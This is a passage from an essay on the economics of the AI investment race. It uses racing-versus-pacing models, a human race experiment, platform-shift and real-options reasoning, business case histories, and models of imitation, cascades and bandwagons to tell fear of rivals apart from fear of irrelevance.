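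Which plans are equilibria depends on the "effective hazard", λ_eff. This is the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual risk, which may grow as the companies pull further ahead of safety. In symbols it is 1/*R* − (*r* − α + β), where *R* is the value of racing forever from the threshold, per unit of current profit. If the risk above the threshold is constant, λ_eff is simply that risk. There are three regions:

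- If λ_eff is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the companies cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- If λ_eff is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ_eff is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The pacing plan exists only if λ_eff ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β), that is, only if the companies would earn at least as much by pacing together as by racing together.

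Suppose the risk above the threshold is constant, with *r* = 0.15, α = 0.20, β = 0.10 and *g* = 0.5, all measured per year. If both companies race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. If both pace, they advance half as fast and their profits grow by 5 per cent. Pacing together therefore lowers their profit growth by 5 percentage points, and is worthwhile if it avoids a risk of disaster of at least 5 per cent a year. A company that slows down alone still suffers the full effect of its rival's progress, so its profits don't grow at all. This lowers its growth by 10 percentage points, and is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10 per cent a year.

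Between 5 and 10 per cent, each company wants to pace if the other will and race if the other will, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma accelerating is best whatever the other does. Both companies would prefer to pace, so their problem is trust. Below 5 per cent, both prefer to race, so they wouldn't gain from an agreement to slow down. Everyone else might still want them to slow down, because the model counts a disaster only as lost profits.

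An early agreement is also easier to reach than a late one. Suppose the risk is 7.5 per cent a year and the two companies are level but already above the threshold. According to the formulas, they will pause to let safety catch up if that takes less than about two years. A longer pause would sacrifice too much growth, so they would keep racing.

### How a rival can make restraint easier

Raising β from 0.10 to 0.15 means that a rival's progress does more harm. The annual risk at which pacing becomes possible then falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, while the annual risk at which racing stops being an equilibrium stays at 10 per cent.

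| Yearly risk of disaster | β = 0.10 | β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Only racing | Only racing |
| 2.5% to 5% | Only racing | Racing or pacing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Only pacing | Only pacing |

The more a company suffers from its rival's progress, the more it gains when its rival slows down too, so fear of a rival can make a joint slowdown easier. Raising α, the independent attraction of progress, makes a joint slowdown harder. If α goes from 0.20 to 0.24 with β at 0.10, the two cutoffs rise to 7 and 12 per cent.

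This is an inference from the cutoffs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives formal results for other changes, showing that faster safety progress, higher risk and greater patience all favour pacing. The inference about β is also reliable only if the risk is constant. If risk grows with the distance above the threshold, a higher β makes the later, more dangerous years of a race count for less, which lowers λ_eff as well as the cutoff. When safety advances almost as fast as the companies can, the fall in λ_eff can reverse the result. For example, with the same *r* and α, and risk proportional to distance, raising β from 0.10 to 0.125 means risk must rise about an eighth more steeply before joint pacing is possible.

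The model also leaves out new entrants. If two real companies slowed down, a third might take their customers, and the effect on their agreement would depend on how they could defend themselves. If outsiders reduced both companies' profits at a fixed rate whatever the two did, the effect would be the same as more impatience, which doesn't change the cutoffs when risk is constant. But if a company could keep its customers only by improving its own models, outsiders would in effect raise α, and it would take a greater danger to make the two companies slow down. Fear of irrelevance probably works like this, by raising α. A company can therefore have a high β, which makes a deal with its rival easier, and also a high α, which makes it harder.

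### What each company can see

So far, the companies in the model have seen each other's progress immediately. Real developers use AI systems internally before releasing them, so a rival sees their progress late. In another version of the model, capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A company that breaks an agreement to pace can then go at full speed unnoticed and build a lead. It keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing after finding out.

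In the numerical example, the delay an agreement can survive depends heavily on the annual risk. At 5 per cent it can survive no delay, at 6 per cent about two years, and at 7.5 per cent about six. Above 10 per cent the delay doesn't matter, because a company would pace even if its rival raced. If the delay is longer than the agreement can survive, the companies again face something close to the prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, in each company to report on unreleased models could shorten the delay.

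This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety only once, so a team can use information only to judge how close its competitors are. Companies that keep watching each other can also respond to what they see, and the prospect of a response gives each a reason to hold back.

Even then, more information doesn't always help. A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a company that stops can never start again, and that each company suspects its rival might be a type that never stops. If they trust each other too little, they always race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can at first make an early stop less likely, because each company would rather wait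 for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is fast enough.

### An experiment with human players

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) provided the theory behind the first large experiment on AI races. In its model, developers can skip safety work to move faster, but they risk a setback that makes them lose everything. When skipping it makes them 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large and close, their choice depends on the risk of a setback. Below about 33 per cent, they skip safety work and are collectively better off for it. Above about 78 per cent, they do the safety work. In between, they tend to skip it, although they would be collectively better off if everyone did it.

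In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people recruited online play a similar game. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback rose in proportion to how often the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had played unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk.

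The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, although the theory predicts safe development at 90 per cent and unsafe development at 60. A separate test of players' appetite for risk also failed to predict their choices. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, seem to have chosen unsafe development somewhat more often, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

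Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In their main analysis, the opponent's last move was the strongest predictor. If the opponent had just played unsafe, the odds that a player would play unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the specification. In the analysis they had registered in advance, a player's own last move mattered most, and the effect of the opponent's last move was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

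The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. In the simplest analysis that includes players' positions, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. In the fullest analysis, being ahead was associated with safer play, but only if both players had just played safe, and the result barely reached statistical significance. For a player who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimate links being ahead with less safe play. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of past conduct, because players get ahead by playing unsafe. The researchers describe these findings as exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

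Even a clear result would not have separated fear of a rival from fear of irrelevance, because every player had one opponent and nobody could be shut out of the game. Isolating fear of a rival would require some players to race against a fixed timetable instead of a person. If they played unsafe just as often, a particular opponent could not be the reason. Testing fear of irrelevance would require a rising standard that players had to meet to be paid at all, and a comparison group excused from it. Players who copied an opponent's last move could also have been retaliating, or guessing that the opponent had worked out how to play.

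Using language models instead of people might make such variations cheaper to run, but the models are a poor substitute for human players and a worse one for company boards. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested leading models on the original game and on a version with more than two companies, and found that they settled on more extreme policies than people do.

### What fear of a rival should look like in practice

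If a company races mainly out of fear of a particular rival, it should respond more to that rival than to the industry as a whole. It should speed up when the rival catches up, ease off when the rival falls well behind, and react more strongly to the rival's new model than to an equally good one from another company. High spending alone is weak evidence of this fear, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are so close together that the patent-race models predict heavy spending by all three anyway.

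Companies well behind the frontier provide a better test. In the patent-race models, a company with no prospect of taking the lead either quits or gambles on an unusual approach. One that keeps funding the same kind of research as the leaders for years more likely wants a place in the industry or has customers to serve. I put only moderate weight on this, since Zizzo's volunteers didn't give up when they should have under the theory, and executives may be just as stubborn.

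A company that mainly feared one rival should also welcome the kind of pacing that several chief executives endorsed in 2026, limited to itself and that rival. It would care a great deal about seeing the rival's unreleased models.

A company's reaction to a rival's setback is easy to misread. If OpenAI's sales stall and Anthropic then orders less computing power, Anthropic may feel less threatened by OpenAI, or it may have concluded that customers want less AI than it had thought. The smaller order would suggest that Anthropic had been buying more out of fear of OpenAI only if Anthropic's own sales were still growing as expected.

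## Why companies invest so as not to miss a platform shift

A platform shift changes the technology that an industry's products are built on, as when smartphones took over much of what people did on desktop computers. A company that expects such a shift may have good reason to hurry even if it can't name a rival, as long as it believes that missing the shift would cost far more than preparing for one that never comes.

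Suppose a company could spend $200 billion on data centres that will be worthless unless AI transforms its industry. If AI does transform it and the company hasn't built them, the company will end up $1,000 billion worse off than if it had. Call the wasted money C, the loss from absence L and the probability of the shift p. On average, building wastes (1 − p)C and staying out loses pL, so building is the better choice when

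p > C/(C + L).

With these invented figures, the cutoff is 200/1,200, or about 17 per cent. The company should build if it thinks the chance of a shift is higher than that, even if it thinks the shift probably won't happen. The formula doesn't include competitors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google have both defended their spending in roughly these terms.

A company that follows this rule will often look foolish. If it faces six possible shifts, each right at the cutoff, it can expect five not to happen. It would waste $1,000 billion on those five to avoid losing $1,000 billion on the sixth, which is a fair trade only if it can survive the five losses. Amodei worried that a developer might not survive even one such mistake when ordering compute. The rule therefore suits a company with a large, profitable older business better than one that depends on next year's growth to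 pay its bills.

The rule is also easy to abuse, because nobody can measure L. Raising it to $10,000 billion lowers the cutoff to about 2 per cent, and no executive can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent one. Stratechery raised the possibility that AI "simply obsoletes everything", though it called the most dire predictions unlikely. An executive who gave that possibility even a little weight could use the rule to justify almost any budget.

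### What moves the cutoff

The loss is $1,000 billion only if a company that misses the start can never get in. If it could wait until the shift was obvious and still recover part of the loss, the case for building early would weaken quickly. The estimate of $200 billion in waste may also be too high, since a company can rent out empty data centres or use them for something else.

| Assumption | C | L | Cutoff |
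|---|---|---|---|
| No late entry, nothing recovered | 200 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Late entry recovers 60% of the loss | 200 | 400 | 33% |
| Late entry recovers 90% of the loss | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Half the cost of the data centres is recoverable | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

The formula also treats L as fixed, whatever other companies do. Suppose that $600 billion of L is profit from new AI products and $400 billion is profit from an old business that the company could protect by building. If every company builds, competition might cut the new profit to $150 billion. L would then be $550 billion, and the cutoff would be 27 per cent. A newcomer with no old business would have only the $150 billion to lose, so its cutoff would rise from 25 to 57 per cent. Competition should therefore deter newcomers more than established companies, which may keep building even in a market where nobody expects to make much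 money.

But L includes only losses that building would prevent. If AI will destroy the old business whether or not the company builds, that business's profits don't belong in the calculation. A newspaper that was bound to lose its classified advertisements to free websites could not save them by having its own website. Executives who count everything AI threatens as the cost of underinvesting make the case for spending look much stronger than it is.

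### Waiting and growing

So far the company has had to invest now or never. Usually it can also wait. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) is the standard account of why waiting is valuable. A company that can postpone an irreversible investment holds something like a financial option, a right to invest with no obligation. Investing uses up the option, so the investment has to earn enough to make up for losing it.

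In another invented example, a data centre costs 100 to build and is equally likely to be worth 180 or 40. Building it today earns 10 on average. A company that waits a year to learn its value, and builds only in the good case, has an even chance of earning 80, or 40 on average. If the possible values are instead 200 and 20, building today still earns 10 on average, but waiting now earns 50. More uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting because a company that waits can still profit from the good case and avoid building in the bad one.

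That result assumes the company's place in the market will still be there in a year. In *Strategic Growth Options*, Kulatilaka and Perotti (1998) studied markets in which investing early makes a company better able to exploit later growth. The early investor gains market share because others either stay out or give up some of their share to a stronger competitor. When this advantage is large, more uncertainty encourages investment.

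Using the same figures, suppose nobody can build the full data centre until next year, but a company can run a pilot project now for 45. Companies without a pilot will get only half the market's value, at most 100, so they can't profit from a data centre that costs 100. With possible values of 180 and 40, the pilot gives an even chance of earning 80, so it is worth 40, less than it costs. With values of 200 and 20, it is worth 50, and the company should run it.

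So whether a company should hurry under uncertainty depends on whether early spending buys something that later spending can't. Chips are a poor reason to hurry, because next year's will be better. Customers' habits, a connection to the electricity grid and a team that has already trained several models are harder to acquire late. The growth argument also justifies a pilot project more easily than a data centre. An executive who calls a $200 billion building programme an option may be describing a full commitment, with little left to decide once the results come in.

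### Threats from outside the list of rivals

Companies can easily miss the start of a shift because it often begins among customers they don't serve. In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) examined thirty years of the computer business and concluded that the important competition was between platforms rather than companies. New platforms grew up in new market segments and only later challenged the established ones, a process Bresnahan and Greenstein called "indirect entry".

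Personal computers first sold to people who would never have bought a mainframe. According to *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012), IBM's mainframe managers denied throughout the 1980s that smaller machines could take work from mainframes, but by the early 1990s this was happening. A manager who watched only other mainframe makers would have missed the threat.

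Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) explained why good managers might miss a platform shift. A "sustaining" innovation improves a product in ways a company's best customers already value. A "disruptive" innovation is at first worse by those customers' standards, but it is cheaper or more convenient and appeals to other customers. Established makers of disk drives kept rejecting smaller drives because their main customers had no use for them and they expected low profits. The small drives improved until those customers wanted them too, and by then newer companies were ahead. If Christensen was right, a company that waits for its own customers to ask for a new technology will enter too late.

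The pattern Christensen described may be less common than its fame suggests. In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of the examples in his books and found that only about 9 per cent matched all the main elements of his theory. The theory is therefore weak evidence that late entry fails in any particular industry.

The theory can still help identify what a given company stands to lose. Stratechery applied it to Microsoft and classed AI as sustaining for Azure, the cloud business that rents out computing power, and potentially disruptive for Microsoft 365, which charges for each office worker who uses it. If AI replaces office workers, customers could spend more on Azure and less on Microsoft 365. Microsoft can therefore have reason to fear for one of its products even if AI doesn't threaten the company's survival.

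In *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996), Andrew Grove, who ran Intel, described strategic inflection points, times when the basic conditions of a business change so much that its old strategy stops working. The cause may be a competitor, a technology, a regulator or a shift in what customers want. Intel went through one in the mid-1980s, when Japanese manufacturers made its original memory-chip business unprofitable and it turned to microprocessors. Grove argued that managers have to act before the evidence is clear, while the old business is still healthy enough to pay for the transition.

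This is close to the unequal-loss argument and has the same weakness, because a manager who acts before the evidence is clear will respond to many false alarms. Grove offered judgement and open debate, not a formula, for distinguishing these from real shifts. Despite its vigilance, Intel later missed the move to smartphones and, in Stratechery's account, failed to build another business to make up for it.

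### Newspapers that paid up and changed little

Even a company that sees the shift coming and invests in it may not adapt. Clark Gilbert, a management scholar (not the Richard Gilbert who studied patents), showed this in a 2005 study of how American newspapers responded to the internet. He distinguished two kinds of inertia, *resource rigidity*, a failure to change where the money goes, and *routine rigidity*, a failure to change how people use it.

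Newspaper managers who saw the internet as a threat to their advertising overcame their reluctance to fund online ventures. But the sense of threat made them even more rigid in how they worked. Senior managers kept decisions to themselves, allowed fewer experiments and relied on the staff and skills they already had. Newspapers spent heavily on websites that closely resembled the printed paper, though the internet would have let them offer readers and advertisers quite different services.

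Gilbert's remedy was to put the new business in a separate unit. The parent company would fund the unit out of fear, while the people in it could treat the internet as an opportunity. Kaplan and Henderson (2005), in *Inertia and Incentives*, called the record of such units mixed because the units often struggle to question old assumptions about technology, markets and business models.

A later study only partly confirmed Gilbert's findings. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* reports that Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and co-authors studied German booksellers and European mobile phone companies. They found that the prospect of a loss led managers to commit money only when they felt a medium degree of control over events. Presumably managers who feel helpless think spending is pointless, while those who feel fully in control don't think it's urgent. The prospect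 of a gain could also lead managers to commit money, as long as they felt some control, so heavy spending alone doesn't prove that a company is acting out of fear.

Bresnahan and colleagues argue instead that the trouble arises because an old and a new business may have to share something that no reorganisation can split, such as the company's reputation. IBM gave its personal computer division unusual independence in the early 1980s, and the division built a $4 billion business, which on its own would have been the world's third-largest computer company. But buyers of personal computers wanted cheap machines quickly, while IBM's mainframe customers wanted reliability and predictable upgrades. From 1985 IBM made the division consult the rest of the company. The division's computers then came out later than competitors' and cost more, and in 1988 other manufacturers agreed on a technical standard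 without IBM.

IBM had entered in time, hired capable people and spent enough. If Bresnahan and colleagues are right, its managers were also acting rationally, because what suited the new business would have damaged a more profitable old one. The unequal-loss formula assumes that a company that invests in a new business will secure a place in it, but IBM held its place for only a few years.

### Microsoft and the internet

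Microsoft's response to the internet is unusually well documented, because an antitrust case made many of its internal emails and memos public. In April 1994 some employees proposed to senior managers that Microsoft make a web browser. The managers decided to make it easy to connect a Windows computer to the internet but to leave browsers to others. That autumn Bill Gates doubted that anybody would make much money from internet software built on open standards.

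Microsoft invested early in the shift, but in a form of it that didn't happen. It expected shopping, entertainment and other services to move online, and it was investing in its own service, MSN, which would run on Microsoft's standards. It planned for demand to arrive with fast connections early in the 21st century. There seemed to be no rush, because about 100 million people used Windows at the time, while perhaps 4 to 6 million used any wide-area network.

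Netscape's browser spread much faster than that plan allowed for. In April 1995 a group that had been working on the web without official support arranged an evening of browsing for Gates, who stayed at it much of the night. In May he sent his managers a memo, "The Internet Tidal Wave", that put the internet at the centre of the company's plans. He described several ways Windows could lose its value. For instance, a browser might take over the functions of an operating system, or people might go online with a device much cheaper than a PC.

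The first version of Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, was hastily adapted from an existing browser and was far worse than Netscape's. Microsoft set up a separate internet division, which grew to 4,500 people, and by late 1997 it had nearly caught up in quality. Microsoft also required computer manufacturers to install Internet Explorer and threatened those that included Netscape. It won the browser market, which according to Bresnahan and colleagues it could not have done through quality alone. In 2001 an appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly.

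Microsoft entered late and still succeeded, but it used means that few companies have and that were illegal. The victory was also narrower than it looked. Managers in the Windows business regained control of the browser, and many people who had wanted to pursue the internet for its own sake left. By 2012, Bresnahan and colleagues wrote, Microsoft was not particularly important in search, online shopping or social networking, where the most profitable new businesses had emerged.

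Microsoft's conduct after Gates's memo looks more like fear of a rival than fear of irrelevance, although people often cite the memo as a model of the second. After beating Netscape, Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001 and then no major new version until 2006, while the internet kept changing the software business. A company afraid of missing that change would have had reason to keep improving its browser even after Netscape was beaten.

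### Microsoft and smartphones

Microsoft had sold software for pocket computers and phones for years before Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and Google's Android followed in 2008. But Microsoft didn't release its redesigned system, Windows Phone, until late 2010. By then developers were writing their apps for iPhones and Android phones because the customers were there, and customers had little reason to buy a phone without the apps.

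Microsoft couldn't break that circle by spending more. It partnered with Nokia in 2011 and bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 for more than $7 billion. In 2015 it wrote off $7.6 billion on the purchase and announced thousands of job cuts. Windows Phone never won more than a few per cent of the world market.

In 2019 Gates called Microsoft's failure to win Android's position his greatest mistake and put the value of that position at about $400 billion. He also said there was room for only one system besides Apple's. If so, his estimate measures what Microsoft lost by not coming second, and coming third was worth almost nothing. A company in such a market can pay for entry and still be shut out, so comparing only C and L is misleading, because the company also needs to know how many platforms the market will support.

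Missing smartphones did not ruin Microsoft. Stratechery credits the company with accepting the loss and building up its cloud business, which put it in a good position for AI. Amazon started selling cloud computing in 2006, four years before Microsoft launched Azure, and was still well ahead in 2025, but second place proved very valuable. Cloud customers can use several providers and don't need to choose the one everyone else uses. So far, AI looks more like cloud computing than phones in this respect, since developers can send work to more than one company's models. That could change if AI systems that remember years of a customer's work become hard to leave.

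Microsoft did lose the $400 billion opportunity, but it went on to find another, and by April 2019 investors valued the company at more than $1 trillion. An executive who treats missing a platform shift as the end of the company should at least explain why it wouldn't find another opportunity.

### Companies that came late or stayed out

Stories about missed shifts are a biased sample because they cover only shifts that happened. In the early 1990s, many media and technology companies expected interactive television to transform home entertainment and shopping. Time Warner opened an expensive trial network in Florida in 1994 and closed it in 1997. Business schools don't teach cases about the companies that were right to ignore interactive television.

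Even when a shift does happen, latecomers sometimes prosper. Bresnahan and colleagues note that Microsoft was nearly a decade behind Apple in building an operating system around windows, icons and a mouse, yet by 2012 it had more than ten times as many users. Microsoft already supplied the operating system for most of the world's PCs, so its customers could wait for it to catch up.

In August 2000, the German government auctioned licences for third-generation mobile networks, which were supposed to bring the internet to phones. A company could not run such a network without a licence. Seven companies took part. Debitel, which sold contracts on other companies' networks, dropped out when the price rose, and the other six paid about €8.4 billion each. One of them, MobilCom, almost went bankrupt in 2002 and gave its licence back the next year. Another, Quam, closed its business in 2002.

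The mobile internet did arrive, but Debitel could safely stay out because network owners with capacity to fill were willing to let it keep selling their services. It remained one of Germany's larger mobile phone companies until 2008, when MobilCom's successor bought it. A company that skips one part of a new industry can still take part in the rest, especially if other companies have overbuilt.

Debitel is only one company, and it might have fared much worse if the network owners had refused to deal with it. But its experience bears on the size of L, the assumption that matters most in the unequal-loss calculation. A software company that expects to rent good AI models from several competing suppliers has a small L and little need to build its own models. If it expects those suppliers to enter its market and then cut it off, L may be as large as the executives fear.

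### How to recognise fear of irrelevance

A disappointing year for AI sales would help show why companies are investing. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AI will transform its industry, and bad news lowers its estimate to 40 per cent. If it is investing so as not to miss the shift, it should keep building, because 40 per cent is still above its cutoff of 17 per cent. A company that built only to meet demand would order less. But continued building wouldn't prove that a company feared missing the shift, because one that was copying its peers would also keep building for as long as they did.

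A company that fears irrelevance should also be willing to take part in a platform shift without controlling it. It would sign partnerships, buy stakes in several developers and offer customers a choice of models, even if this strengthened its competitors. Stratechery saw access to leading models as a weak point for Microsoft and Amazon. It praised Amazon's Bedrock service as an early bet on keeping its options open, and urged Microsoft to invest in developers other than OpenAI. A company mainly worried about one rival would be slower to finance anyone who might help that rival. Still, companies also commonly work with several suppliers to get a better price.

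If a company invests mainly to avoid missing a platform shift, its budget should depend more on the cost of staying in the market than on the leader's budget. If a cheaper method halved the cost of offering an acceptable model, this company could spend less, while one that wanted to be first would put the savings into a better model. Its largest spending increases should also come after evidence that customers are changing their habits, no matter whose product changed them.

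The strongest evidence that companies invest so as not to miss a platform shift would be a company that had been building as fast as it could, was guaranteed a place on the new platform, and then cut back while its sales were still growing.

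## Why companies copy one another's investments

Companies with similar AI budgets may be copying one another, but the similarity doesn't prove it. If chips get cheaper or customers suddenly want more AI, several companies will raise their spending in the same quarter without copying one another.

*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts the reasons companies copy one another into two groups. In rivalry-based imitation, a company matches a competitor to keep its relative position or to soften the competition between them. In information-based imitation, a company follows another that seems to know more. Only rivalry-based imitation requires a company to see the one it copies as a threat.

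### Whom a company copies

The best clue to why a company copies others is which companies it copies. A company worried about its position should copy close competitors with similar resources, because they could take its customers. One that is looking for information should instead copy whichever company seems well informed, which is often a larger one and may be in another industry. For example, a bank might buy AI because a respected hospital did, even though the two don't compete.

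The level of uncertainty can also suggest why a company is copying. *Hold or hurry?* (Giachetti and Balzano, 2026) summarises the theory that companies mostly match close rivals when they can predict the result fairly well, and follow better-informed companies when they can't.

Matching a rival can make sense even for a company that doubts the rival's judgement. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* (Asaba and Lieberman, 1999) cites Frederick Knickerbocker's 1973 study of American companies that followed one another abroad. If a company matches every move its rival makes, the two gain or lose together, so their relative strength stays about the same. The company gives up a chance to get ahead in return for not falling behind. Its motive is fear of a rival, since it would have nothing to match if the rival stopped. Companies may also copy one another to avoid price wars, which similar companies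 find easier to do without an explicit agreement. This second motive involves neither fear of a rival nor fear of irrelevance, and it would tend to slow a race.

Asaba and Lieberman tested the two explanations using product launches by 48 Japanese soft-drink makers from 1985 to 1991. Copying was common in the industry. For example, a maker of edible oils launched a honey drink in 1985, and it caught on slowly. Suntory, a much better-known company, followed in 1986, and 28 companies launched honey drinks in 1989 alone.

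For ten entirely new drinks, a company was more likely to enter if others had done so in the previous six months, especially if they included any of the five largest makers. Entry by companies of its own size, or with roots in the same industry, such as beer or milk, had no detectable effect. In established categories, the largest makers had no special influence, and companies instead followed others with the same roots. Makers apparently copied others for information when they didn't know whether a drink would sell, and in response to rivals once they did. The evidence is only suggestive, because companies with the same roots may read the market in the same way, and two launches within six months may be a coincidence.

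If AI companies followed the same pattern, they would copy the most prominent companies when deciding whether to enter a market, and their closest competitors when making decisions about products that already sell. But among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the closest competitors are also the best-informed companies, so knowing which company one of them copies doesn't help much in explaining why.

Uncertainty may also make companies wait. Giachetti and Balzano followed 156 innovations across 114 mobile phone makers from 1992 to 2019. The makers copied one another more slowly during the shifts to digital phones and to smartphones than in calmer years. They were slower still when the pioneer's market share was much larger than their own. That fits a fear of retaliation better than a search for information, which should have made them quicker to follow a market leader. These results are weak evidence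 against the idea that AI companies are building in a hurry because they learn from one another. But the study covered features that other makers could generally license, so waiting hurt them less than it might hurt a company that needs a grid connection.

### How sensible companies can all be wrong

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how copying others to benefit from their information can go wrong even if everyone reasons correctly. In an informational cascade, each decision-maker does best by following those who chose earlier, regardless of its own information.

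Suppose several companies decide in turn whether to build a data centre that costs 50 and is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. Each company has a private report on the centre's value that is right two times out of three. Each can see what earlier companies did, but not their reports.

- Company 1 has a good report, so it puts the chance of success at two in three and builds.
- Company 2 would certainly build if its report were good. If its report were bad, the two reports would cancel out and it would toss a coin. Suppose it builds.
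- Company 3 has a bad report. Company 1's decision raised the odds of success from even to 2 to 1. Company 2's raised them only to 5 to 2, since it might have tossed a coin. The bad report halves them to 5 to 4, which is still a 56 per cent chance of success, so Company 3 builds.

Company 3 is right to ignore its report, because the data centre is worth about 56 on average and costs 50. But it would also have built with a good report, so Company 4 learns nothing from Company 3's decision and faces the same choice. Every later company builds as well, and none of their reports is ever revealed.

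With these figures, Bikhchandani and colleagues' formulas imply that the group settles on the wrong choice about 29 per cent of the time. A single company relying on its own report would be wrong 33 per cent of the time, so a long line of companies does hardly better than one. If 21 companies had instead shared their reports and chosen what most of them favoured, they would have been wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. Two early refusals can likewise keep everyone out of a good investment.

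A cascade is easy to break because it is based on little information. If someone published a bad report as reliable as the private ones, the next company with a bad report of its own would put the odds at 5 to 8 and decide not to build. The result would be the same whether three or three hundred companies had already built.

One company's data centre doesn't change what another's is worth, so companies that copy one another's investments are using them only as evidence that the investment is worthwhile. Neither fear of rivals nor fear of irrelevance plays any part. If one company stopped investing, the others would take it as bad news about the investment, whereas a company that feared a rival would be relieved.

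AI developers also reveal more than the companies in the example do, since they choose how much to spend, revise the amount every few months and report some of their sales. Copying can still mislead them. In Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's (2023) model of the whole economy, investors who start out too optimistic about a new technology invest heavily, mistake one another's spending for evidence that the technology is good, and invest still more until they discover the error. Lieberman and Asaba illustrate the waste this can cause with the optical fibre that telecommunications companies laid during the internet boom, which left a glut of capacity.

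### Why managers prefer to be wrong together

Managers in a cascade still want what is best for the company, but Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers may also copy one another to protect their reputations, even when their own information points the other way. In their model, nobody knows at first which managers are able. Able managers tend to reach the same view because they see the same evidence, while the others are only guessing. If a manager contradicts an earlier one, the market suspects that at least one of them is guessing. If both make the same mistake, the market can attribute it to bad luck that would have misled able managers too.

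Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's model that, except in degenerate cases, managers herd even if the able ones don't see the same evidence. Reputational herding may therefore arise more easily than Scharfstein and Stein thought.

An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a chief executive thinks a large AI investment has a 30 per cent chance of paying off. Boards dismiss 10 per cent of executives who are wrong along with their peers, 60 per cent of those who are wrong alone, and none who are right. If peers invest, the executive has a 7 per cent chance of losing the job by investing and an 18 per cent chance by holding back. If peers hold back, the chance is 42 per cent by investing and 3 per cent by holding back.

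| | Peers invest | Peers stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive invests** | 7% | 42% |
| **Executive stays out** | 18% | 3% |

The executive's job is safer when the company does what its peers do. If peers invest, investing is the safer choice when the chance of success is above 14 per cent, but if they stay out, the chance has to be above 86 per cent. The 14 per cent figure comes from the same formula as the cutoff for a company afraid of missing a platform shift, with the executive's job in place of the company's money. So when an executive says that investing too little is riskier than investing too much, this may be true for the executive's job but not for the company.

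Reputational herding comes from executives' fear of losing their own jobs. This differs from fear of a rival or of irrelevance, because guaranteeing the company a place in the industry would not protect the executive. It should be weakest where nobody can dismiss the person in charge. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so reputational herding explains Meta's spending less well than it would if a hired chief executive ran the company.

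### When staying out costs more as others join

Abrahamson and Rosenkopf's *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons* (1993) modelled how the number of organisations that adopt something new puts pressure on the rest. In an institutional bandwagon, the rest fear looking different from the many adopters, while in a competitive bandwagon they fear that their results will fall below average if the adopters profit.

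Suppose ten companies are considering the same AI investment. The first expects to profit from it. If competitors didn't matter, the second would lose $1 billion by investing, the third $3 billion, and so on, rising by $2 billion each time to $17 billion for the tenth. But each company expects that staying out will cost it $3 billion for every competitor that has invested. Once the first company invests, the second would rather lose $1 billion than $3 billion, so it invests too. The third would then lose $6 billion by staying out but only $3 billion by investing. By the time the tenth company decides, staying out would cost it $27 billion, so it invests and loses $17 billion. All ten invest, although nine of them would have been better off if nobody had.

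The competitive bandwagon is the form of copying closest to fear of irrelevance. The tenth company's fear depends on how many others have invested, not which ones. If one competitor withdrew, staying out would still cost the tenth company $24 billion, and it would not withdraw until four others had. Stopping the bandwagon takes several companies, even though one was enough to start it. In an industry of two companies, the same calculation would amount to fear of a rival. Below-average results are also a milder danger than losing one's place altogether, so a competitive bandwagon can start well before any company's survival is in question.

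Companies that join an institutional bandwagon only to avoid looking odd are driven by neither fear of rivals nor fear of irrelevance. But a young laboratory depends on investors and recruits, who may leave if they think it has dropped out of the race. Such a laboratory could lose its place by looking different, so it would copy other companies out of fear of irrelevance.

Using a later version of the model, Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999) found in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* that bandwagons occur even when organisations learn that earlier adopters lost money. This happens in the ten-company example because most of the companies expected a loss from the start and invested to avoid a bigger one.

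### Companies that buy AI

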